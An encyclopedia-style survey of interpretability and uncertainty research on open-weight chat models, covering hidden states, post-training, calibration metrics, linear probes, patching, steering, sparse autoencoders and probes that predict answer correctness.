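# Open-weight chat models in research on hidden states and uncertainty

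## Chat models, hidden states and ways to measure uncertainty

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its trained parameters for download, with or without the training data. The families researchers use most include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, the Mistral models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Each family includes chat models, also called instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record every intermediate number it computes while producing an answer. Many studies use these numbers to examine whether a model represents that a statement is true, that it lacks a fact, or that its own answer is probably wrong, and whether its output reflects this. It is still hard to establish how far a finding from one model holds for that model in other settings, and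 whether it holds for other models at all.

### Next tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. To generate text, a program picks the next token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

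A chat model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every vector. A layer's attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward step transforms the result. The vector for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. Because attention can't use later tokens, a hidden state can reflect only its own token and those before it.

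At the last token, a final matrix turns the top layer's hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. If YES has a score of 2, NO has a score of 0, and the other tokens have negligible probabilities, the probability of YES is *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or about 0.88. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, called the answer margin, which is 2 here.

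Qwen3-1.7B, the main model studied in Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has 28 layers, 2,048 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Counting the initial vectors, even this small model produces 29 × 2,048 numbers, about 59,000, for each token of a prompt. Kazei kept only the states at the last prompt token, before the model had generated anything. These states can draw on the entire prompt, and the one at the top layer is one matrix multiplication away from the scores for the first answer token. States at later tokens would also reflect the words the model had already produced.

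The choice of token position depends on the research question. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave models a text followed by a question about it, and recorded hidden states separately at the text, the question and the last position. Information about the text can reach the answer only through later positions, so a property may be readable at the text but never reach the answer. A claim about "the hidden state" is therefore incomplete without a layer and a token.

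### How a base model becomes a chat model

Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training is everything that turns a base model into a dependable conversational system.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete case, with data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for each stage. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on long documents. The 100 billion tokens deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The base models had therefore already been trained on the question-and-answer format, which matters when a study uses the base version as a baseline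 from before chat training.

Post-training of the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines SFT as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as earlier training, so only the data change. Ettinger and colleagues used 2.15 million prompts for this stage. They then trained the model on preferences by direct preference optimisation (DPO), using about 260,000 prompts. Each example pairs a better response with a worse one, and training makes the better one relatively more probable. For many of these pairs, the developers took the better response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the worse one from a model about fifty times smaller. DPO needs no separate reward model, unlike the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains one on preferences and then optimises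 the chat model against it.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates answers, a fixed rule checks whether each one has the correct final number or obeys the stated constraint, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.

This recipe has no separate stage for safety tuning, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. Safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the SFT prompts (5%) and about 27,000 of the DPO prompts (10%). Comparing checkpoints before and after either stage will not isolate the effect of safety tuning, because each stage also teaches mathematics, coding and style. SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct also started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, not directly from the base model.

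Other developers order the training stages differently. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a stage called charter alignment. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose sharply over the alignment stages. The term "chat model" thus describes how a model is used without specifying how it was trained, and two chat models may have little else in common.

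### One question in two formats

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template is the fixed markup that shows which parts come from the user and which from the assistant. In plain text, a researcher might write "Question: Which city is the capital of Australia? Answer:" and read the probabilities for the token after the final colon. A typical chat template instead puts only the question between markers that open and close the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the answer starts.

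The markers differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, compares two chat models that share a Mistral base model but no markers. It warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

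The chat template affects work on hidden states because its markers are tokens with hidden states of their own. The last position before the answer is now usually a marker, where plain text had a colon. A base model and a chat model that each receive their customary format differ in both training and format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separate these differences by running the base model on plain text, the chat model on the same plain text, and the chat model with its template.

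### Measures of uncertainty

The measure that takes the least computation uses the output probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Multiplying them gives longer answers lower scores: at 0.95 per token, a two-token answer scores 0.90 and a ten-token answer 0.60. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, average the token probabilities instead, and Kazei averages their logarithms. Both averages still have a deeper problem, identified in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). Many sentences express the same meaning, so token probabilities mix doubt about wording with doubt about fact. Conversely, Kazei found that refusals from Qwen3-1.7B had high token probabilities because their phrasing is so predictable, even though they are statements of ignorance.

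Entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all possible next tokens, so it depends on the whole distribution, while token probability depends only on the chosen token. With natural logarithms, two options at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, a 0.9 to 0.1 split gives 0.33, and certainty gives 0.

Both of those measures come from the same query that produces the answer. P(True) needs a second query, in which the researcher presents the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The researcher then takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. A variant in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) samples the verdict repeatedly and counts how often it is "True", which also works when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

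A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage or as a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigned them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The experimenters chose this spacing, and any calibration figure computed from the phrases depends on it. Stated confidence also shifts with the wording of the prompt, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), and prompting alone does not reliably correct overconfidence.

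The remaining measures are based on how well a model's answers agree when it is given the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The best known, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group only if a language-inference model judges that each entails the other. Suppose ten samples on Australia's capital give "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" four times and "Sydney" twice. The entropy is 1.05 over the three strings but only 0.50 over the two meanings, which have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, because the first figure also counts differences in phrasing. This version counts samples, while others add up the model's probabilities within each group. Agreement can be misleading because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

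### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two senses. Calibration means that the scores match frequencies, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the exact scores are. These ten invented answers show how much calibration and discrimination can differ.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
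|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | yes |
| B | 0.96 | yes |
| C | 0.94 | yes |
| D | 0.92 | no |
| E | 0.88 | yes |
| F | 0.86 | no |
| G | 0.84 | no |
| H | 0.82 | no |
| I | 0.76 | no |
| J | 0.74 | no |

AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four correct and six wrong answers make 24 correct-wrong pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except E against D, so AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96.

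Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

- From 0.9 to 1.0 there are four answers with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.75. The gap is 0.20 and contributes 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.
- From 0.8 to 0.9 there are four, with average confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.25. The gap is 0.60 and contributes 0.24.
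- From 0.7 to 0.8 there are two, with average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0. The gap is 0.75 and contributes 0.15.

The ECE is 0.47, which is very poor. The scores rank the answers almost perfectly, but they average 0.87 when only 40% of the answers are right.

If every score is replaced with 0.4, ECE falls to zero because 40% of the answers are correct, and AUROC falls to 0.5 because the scores no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence is easier to fix than a failure to rank answers. With some labelled answers, a researcher can scale down overconfident scores while keeping their order, but rescaling a constant score can't produce a ranking.

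The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score is 0.41 for the table and 0.24 for the constant. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classifies the Brier score and ECE as measures of calibration, and AUROC as a measure of ranking. This division is slightly too simple, because good ranking also lowers the Brier score. A forecaster who gave 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one would have a Brier score of zero.

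ECE values from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. Tan and colleagues score one confidence per question, for the answer the model gave. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use four-option questions and score the confidence in every option, including the three wrong ones. The type of answer also matters. When the answer is a multiple-choice letter, the next-token probability covers the entire response. For long free answers, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) stresses that calibration has to concern meanings, which next-token probabilities do not capture directly.

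### Probes and directions

All the measures so far work from a model's output. A probe works from its hidden states. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether the answer will be correct, while the language model itself stays fixed. The linear probe has the form

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

*h* is the hidden state, and *w* · *h* multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds the products. The constant *b* shifts this total, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for examples with the property and low for the rest.

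A simpler method needs no training. It subtracts the mean hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the correct answers, giving *d* = mean(correct) − mean(wrong). Both *w* and *d* are directions, vectors along which the property varies, but they may not coincide.

A two-dimensional example shows that the difference of means and the weights of a probe can point in different directions. Let the states for three correct answers be (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), and for three wrong answers (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so *d* = (2, 1). Projecting each state on *d* by computing 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ gives 5, 8 and 11 for the correct answers and 0, 3 and 6 for the wrong ones. The groups overlap, and a cut-off halfway between the means, at 5.5, misclassifies two of the six. A probe with *w* = (4, −4) and *b* = −2 classifies all six correctly. Its output depends only on *h*₁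 − *h*₂, which is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, giving outputs of 0.88 and 0.12. The two directions are 72° apart because the difference of means depends only on the centres of the groups, while the probe can discount variation that both groups share.

Something similar happens in real models. Kazei measured an angle of 63° in Qwen3-1.7B between the probe's direction and the difference of means for refusals against wrong answers. The direction a paper reports for a property is usually the one its method picks out, and another method may find a different one.

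Kazei had 784 questions and 2,048 numbers per hidden state, so the probe was flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the sample. To counter this, Kazei compressed each state to its 16 main axes of variation before fitting the probe, and measured accuracy only on held-out questions.

### Decodable information and used information

Suppose the six states above sit at the top layer, and that the model's answer margin between YES and NO is *h*₁ + *h*₂. Moving the state (3, 2) to (2.5, 2.5) lowers the probe's output from 0.88 to 0.12, as if a correct answer had become a wrong one, but the margin stays at 5. The probe therefore extracts a quantity from the hidden state that has no influence on the answer.

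Information is decodable if a classifier, called a probe, can recover it from hidden states, and a model uses that information if changing it would change what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues write that an accurate probe shows a correlation between states and labels but gives no evidence that the model relies on the encoded information. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, in which the researcher adds or removes a direction in the hidden state while the model runs and observes the output.

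Laubrock describes the same gap in terms of two steps, either of which can fail on its own. In encoding, the model turns a text into an internal representation, and in readout, it turns that representation into an answer. When the models were given true and false statements, some of them negated, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement was true in every model Laubrock tested, but several of the base models gave answers that did not use this information.

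## What released weights let researchers do

To record a model's hidden states or intervene on them, researchers need a copy of the model they can run and alter. The companies behind the best-known commercial chat models sell access through an application programming interface (API), which takes in a conversation and returns a reply. Research on internal uncertainty therefore relies mostly on open-weight models.

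### What a commercial interface returns

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes one such interface, which returns the text of the reply and, on request, the log probability of each token in it. A user can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. This is enough for some measures of uncertainty. Taking the logarithm of a softmax subtracts the same amount from every score, so the gap between two log probabilities equals the gap between the underlying scores. If YES and NO are both among the 20 tokens, the researcher can compute the answer margin exactly.

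Entropy is harder to calculate because it depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the top token has probability 0.71 and the next 19 have 0.01 each, leaving 0.10 for the rest of the vocabulary. The 20 visible tokens contribute 1.12 to the entropy. The missing 0.10 adds 0.46 if ten more tokens have 0.01 each, but 1.42 if it is spread evenly over the rest of a vocabulary as large as Qwen3's. The total could therefore be 1.58 or 2.54, and a researcher can't tell which from the interface's output. The interface also returns probabilities only for tokens the model generated, so a researcher can't use it to score an answer another model wrote.

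Even these probabilities are not always available. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported server errors when they requested probabilities for two or more candidate tokens per position from several GPT-5 models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface but ignores the settings for log probabilities and the random seed. Without probabilities, a researcher can still ask the model to state its confidence or sample several answers to the same question, since both methods need only text.

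### What each experiment needs

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that commercial interfaces do not return hidden states or the gradients that training uses. With an open-weight model, researchers can attach a few lines of code to a layer to copy its output while the model runs. A probing study needs only these copies and a label for each answer. The copies can be small. Kazei's copies for all 784 questions take up 93 megabytes at two bytes per number.

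Patching also requires the ability to overwrite hidden states during a run. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used patching in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* to find where a model holds facts. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its hidden states. They then ran it repeatedly on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", each time replacing the hidden state at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the Paris sentence. For each run, they measured the log ratio of the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. Where the replacement pushed the answer towards TRUE, the hidden state carried information that the answer depended on.

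Steering needs the same access. It replaces a hidden state *h* with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is a direction and α sets how much of it to add. Researchers can also set individual values by hand. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three values inside one layer of Llama 3.1 8B changes its output from "truth" to "lie".

Comparing a base model with its chat version requires the weights of both, and commercial services usually offer only the chat version. Tan and colleagues presented two methods that use the base model to estimate confidence in the chat model's answers. The simpler one feeds the chat model's answer to the base model and takes the base model's average token probability as the confidence. The other, which needs less computation, trains a linear map from the chat model's top-layer hidden states to the base model's, then applies the base model's output matrix. Du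 and colleagues patched hidden states from one version into the other to test whether each could use the other's representations. Patching is straightforward only when the two versions have the same layers and hidden states of the same size.

Researchers need a checkpoint from after each stage of post-training to learn which stage caused a change. OLMo 2 comes with these checkpoints, and Tan and colleagues used them to track calibration across stages. Du and colleagues' comparison is less direct because their two post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B come from different developers. The fine-tuned version comes from Tulu 3, a post-training project at the Allen Institute for AI that publishes its data, and the final chat version comes from Meta. Both start from the same base model, but Meta's model never went through the Tulu stage, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the later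 stages of training.

Retraining requires gradients, and some designs also require hidden states. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes fine-tuning that penalises internal activity tied to an unwanted language, so that the model switches languages less often mid-answer. This can't be done through an interface that accepts only example conversations. OpenAI is also closing its simpler service of that kind and will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

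Other researchers can repeat a study only while its model exists. OpenAI will shut down o3 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a month later, although some customers may be able to arrange continued access. Even while a model is available, OpenAI does not guarantee that the same request will produce the same answer. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. Kazei released the code and questions, and always took the most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling. Another researcher can therefore rerun the experiment on identical weights.

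### Models in use

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do. It uses a typical selection of models, with three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers and a 32-billion-parameter model to check whether size matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) covers a wider range of sizes, including base versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters.

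| Family | Version and size | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 3.1 8B | Ashuach and colleagues; Du and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
| | 3.2 3B | Kazei |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5 7B | Ashuach and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
| | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Kazei |
| | Qwen3 32B | Ashuach and colleagues |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2 2B | Kazei |
| | Gemma 2 9B | Ashuach and colleagues; Du and colleagues |
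| | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B (base) | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 7B v0.3 | Du and colleagues |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | OLMo 2 7B | Tan and colleagues |
| Tulu (Allen Institute for AI) | Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | Du and colleagues |

The licences differ. Qwen3 models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Meta and Google set their own terms for Llama and Gemma.

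### Hardware and remote access

Memory largely explains these sizes. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of a 1.7B model take up 3.4 gigabytes and those of an 8B model take up 16 gigabytes. Kazei ran Qwen3-1.7B on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. An 8B model fits easily on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes, and a 70B model needs at least two. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a jump in difficulty beyond that, because a 530B model takes about a terabyte and researchers have to split it across several machines and make the experiment's code work with the split.

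NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) separate the experiment from the machine that runs the model. A researcher writes the reading and patching steps with NNsight, a free software library, which turns them into a compact description of the experiment. NDIF, a shared computing service, receives this description, runs the steps on a model it has already loaded, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Many users can share one loaded copy. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights alone would take 810 gigabytes, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B.

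### Released sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on a model's hidden states to approximate each state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept, such as a language or a tone of apology. For Qwen3-1.7B, *Qwen-Scope* has a dictionary of about 32,000 features at every layer, with either 50 or 100 active at a time. In one case, the model mixed Chinese into a reply to an English prompt. The Qwen team found a highly active feature for Chinese, suppressed it, and got a reply in English only.

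Few academic groups could produce such dictionaries for a whole model family. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The release covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the chat versions. It also includes transcoders, which approximate the output of a feed-forward step from its input. Neither sparse autoencoders nor transcoders reproduce the model exactly. In the original *Gemma Scope* (2024), transcoders harmed the model's next-token predictions more than sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features did.

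The Qwen tools fit chat models less well. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but for six of them the team trained the autoencoders on the base version. Kazei therefore steered the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B with a *Qwen-Scope* feature learned from the base version. This can work, and Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence that base-model autoencoders can reconstruct a chat model's hidden states. However, they might lack features for concepts that emerged only in post-training.

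*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of the gap with autoencoders for the chat versions of Qwen3. They were trained on FineWeb-Edu, which is public, whereas Alibaba used in-house data that outsiders can't inspect. But FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, so even these autoencoders were trained on a chat model processing documents rather than conversations.

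### Why researchers choose chat versions

A chat model usually answers the question and stops, which makes its output easier to grade. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B sort its own answers into correct, wrong and refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its verdicts on all 30 answers in a sample, and a stricter grader with web access agreed substantially across the full set. Researchers can get gradable answers from a base model too. Du and colleagues put four labelled statements, two true and two false, before each test statement, so that base and chat versions would both continue with TRUE or FALSE. This makes the comparison fair but limits the study to one-word answers. Tan and colleagues preferred free-form answers because most people use language models that way.

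Chat models also decline to answer some questions, and a study of how a model handles its own ignorance needs such refusals. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of Kazei's 784 questions. A base model would refuse few, because developers teach most of this behaviour in post-training. Companies also deploy the chat versions, so findings about them apply more directly to the systems people rely on. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* gives this relevance to deployed systems as its reason for choosing chat models.

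### Limits of these models as research objects

Undisclosed post-training data can make a result hard to explain. According to Kazei, the Llama 3 report describes a factuality stage in which Meta trained the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The Qwen3 and Gemma reports mention nothing similar. If Llama's hidden states carry a clearer signal of ignorance, this stage is a plausible cause, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the other models had no such stage. Du and colleagues extracted factual statements from Tulu 3's published fine-tuning data and checked that their results held for material the model had certainly seen. This check is impossible for Meta's own chat models, whose fine-tuning data is unpublished.

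When pre-training data are secret, researchers also can't check whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that Ashuach and colleagues, Kazei, and Tan and colleagues use, dates from 2017, so its questions and answers may well be in the web text these models learned from. A model that has memorised a question and its answer will be right and confident, and a probe might then detect familiar wording instead of knowledge of the fact. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers can at least search them for the questions. Questions about events after a model's training data end avoid the problem, but they are poorly suited to studying what a model knows, because it may know few of the answers. Qwen3-1.7B got only 19.5% of Kazei's right.

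Results also depend on how the researcher runs the model, including the choice of chat template and, for Qwen3, whether thinking mode is on. In this mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kazei turned it off and capped answers at 64 tokens. With thinking on, the reasoning would come between the last prompt token and the answer, and a probe's accuracy at that token could be quite different.

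Habit partly explains the narrow range of model sizes and dates. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing gives 25%, even though much better open models were available. Researchers have since moved to stronger models, but most of the chat models in the table have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2024 or 2025. Findings from these small models may not hold for larger ones, which need separate tests.

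The best open models are much closer to the strongest closed ones than the models in these studies are. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of capability. The gap varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, when GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months for cybersecurity. Much of the distance between the models in these studies and the strongest closed systems therefore comes from the choice of small, older models, not from a lack of capable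 open ones.

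## Probes that predict whether an answer will be right

In the most common experiment on open-weight chat models, a researcher gives a model several thousand questions, marks its answers right or wrong, and trains a probe to predict the marks from the hidden states. If the probe also works on questions outside its training data, the hidden states carry information about correctness. How well the probe works depends heavily on the set-up, above all on which token's hidden state it uses and who marks the answers.

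### The standard study, step by step

A clear example is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which tested the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews.

The researcher first chooses questions that the model gets right some of the time. If the model gets 98% right, the probe has too few errors to learn from. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, therefore looked for datasets on which their models scored in the middle range. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses would count as correct.

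Next, Orgad and colleagues had the model write a free-form answer to each question, always taking the most likely next token, so each question has one answer and one label. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead sampled 30 answers per question and used the share that were right as the label, so 18 right answers give a label of 0.6. This distinguishes a question the model nearly always gets right from one it got right by luck, but it requires generating 30 times as many answers.

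Once the answers are marked, the researcher records the hidden state at a chosen token in each layer and looks for the layer that best predicts the marks. Choosing the layer on the test questions would overstate the probe's accuracy, because the best of many layers scores highest partly by chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer and left them out of the later tests. Early layers predicted correctness poorly in all their models, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. Orgad and colleagues also got their best results from middle to later layers.

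Most probes are logistic regressions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the difference of means, *w*, instead and gave each new question the score

(*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two means and |*w*| is the length of *w*. A positive score puts the question on the same side of the midpoint as the correct answers. About 160 questions were enough for a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. Training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, so almost all the cost lies in running the language model.

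The last step is to test the probe on questions kept out of training, usually with AUROC. If the model has attempted each problem several times, all attempts at the same problem must be in the same split. Otherwise the probe can identify a problem from its training data and score a new attempt by the results of earlier attempts.

### Who marks the answers

The cheapest way to mark answers is to use a fixed rule that compares each one with a reference. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) used word overlap for short answers. For full sentences, where extra words would lower the overlap, it used GPT-4 to compare the answer with the reference. Fixed rules can also mark synonyms wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that its rule had rejected some right answers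 because the model wrote "yes" where the reference had "true", or the reverse. Correcting such errors changed none of the main results by more than two percentage points, but few studies report a check of this kind.

Researchers must also decide how to score refusals. Orgad and colleagues removed them, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Counting refusals as wrong can raise a probe's score without making it any better at spotting confident mistakes. For example, if a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on attempted answers, a fifth of the "wrong" answers are refusals, and the probe ranks every refusal below every correct answer, the AUROC rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80.

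Even a perfect grader records only whether an answer is right, and a model can be right without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and will be right about 75% of the time if it picks integers at random.

### Which token the probe reads

Orgad and colleagues compared probes that read different token positions for the same answers. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", a probe could read the last token of the question, the last token of the whole answer, or "Hartford", which they call the exact answer. They measured the probes' AUROC for their two chat models on trivia and mathematics.

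| Position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| End of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer works best in every column, beating the next-best position by 2 to 18 points. For Mistral on trivia, probing at the end of the answer, as many earlier studies did, works worse than probing before the model has written a word. By the end of the answer, the model may be several clauses past the fact in question and predicting punctuation.

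A probe at the end of the question can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model, sampled ten times, answers a question correctly six times. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same in all ten runs, so the probe gives every answer the same score. At best, that score estimates the model's 60% accuracy on the question. A probe at the exact answer can distinguish the runs because the hidden state there also reflects which answer the model chose. It can also rely on the answer itself, for instance by learning that famous names are more often right. Simple baselines that use only the text can sometimes do as well as a probe.

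Reading hidden states at the exact answer requires finding that answer in the text first, which Orgad and colleagues did with a second pass through a chat model. The choice of position may matter less for scientific conclusions than for a detector's accuracy. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) covers 12 models and reports consistent trends at the end of the full answer, at the end of the exact answer and at the token just before the exact answer.

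### From P(IK) to reading only the question

Kadavath and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, worked with the company's own models before strong open-weight chat models existed. They trained a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. To do this, they added an output at the last token of the question and fine-tuned the entire model, including this output, on trivia questions. P(IK) therefore measures what a model can learn to predict about itself, while a probe on a frozen model tests only whether its hidden states already contained that information in a simple form.

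With 52 billion parameters, the trained model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions. P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state had founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on Idaho's hall of fame before the question. These were all base models, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might work less well after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

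Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the hidden states of a frozen model. They used OPT-6.7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and Llama 2 7B. The dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth so that the classifier could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of one subject.

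Average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing gives 50%. OPT's accuracy ranged from about 81% on cities and companies to about 61% on animals. Asking OPT directly whether a statement was true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. However, most of these tests used sentences written by people or other programs, not by the model being tested. A classifier that recognises false sentences may not recognise the model's own mistakes, because a model that has learned a falsehood as fact will represent it as true.

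Kossen and colleagues trained a probe without reference answers. For each question, they recorded hidden states from the model's most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the cut-off that made entropy as uniform as possible within each group, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden states. The trained probe can be run on a single answer, without the ten extra samples.

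These probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse at the last token of the question. An experiment with Llama 2 7B provided some evidence that they were tracking uncertainty. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data had contained no such passages.

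The entropy probes detected wrong answers on familiar data about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average results ranging from 2.8 AUROC points better to 2.0 points worse. That is a strong result for a method trained without being given the correct answers. Its weakness is that when the model repeats the same error in all ten samples, the label records low uncertainty.

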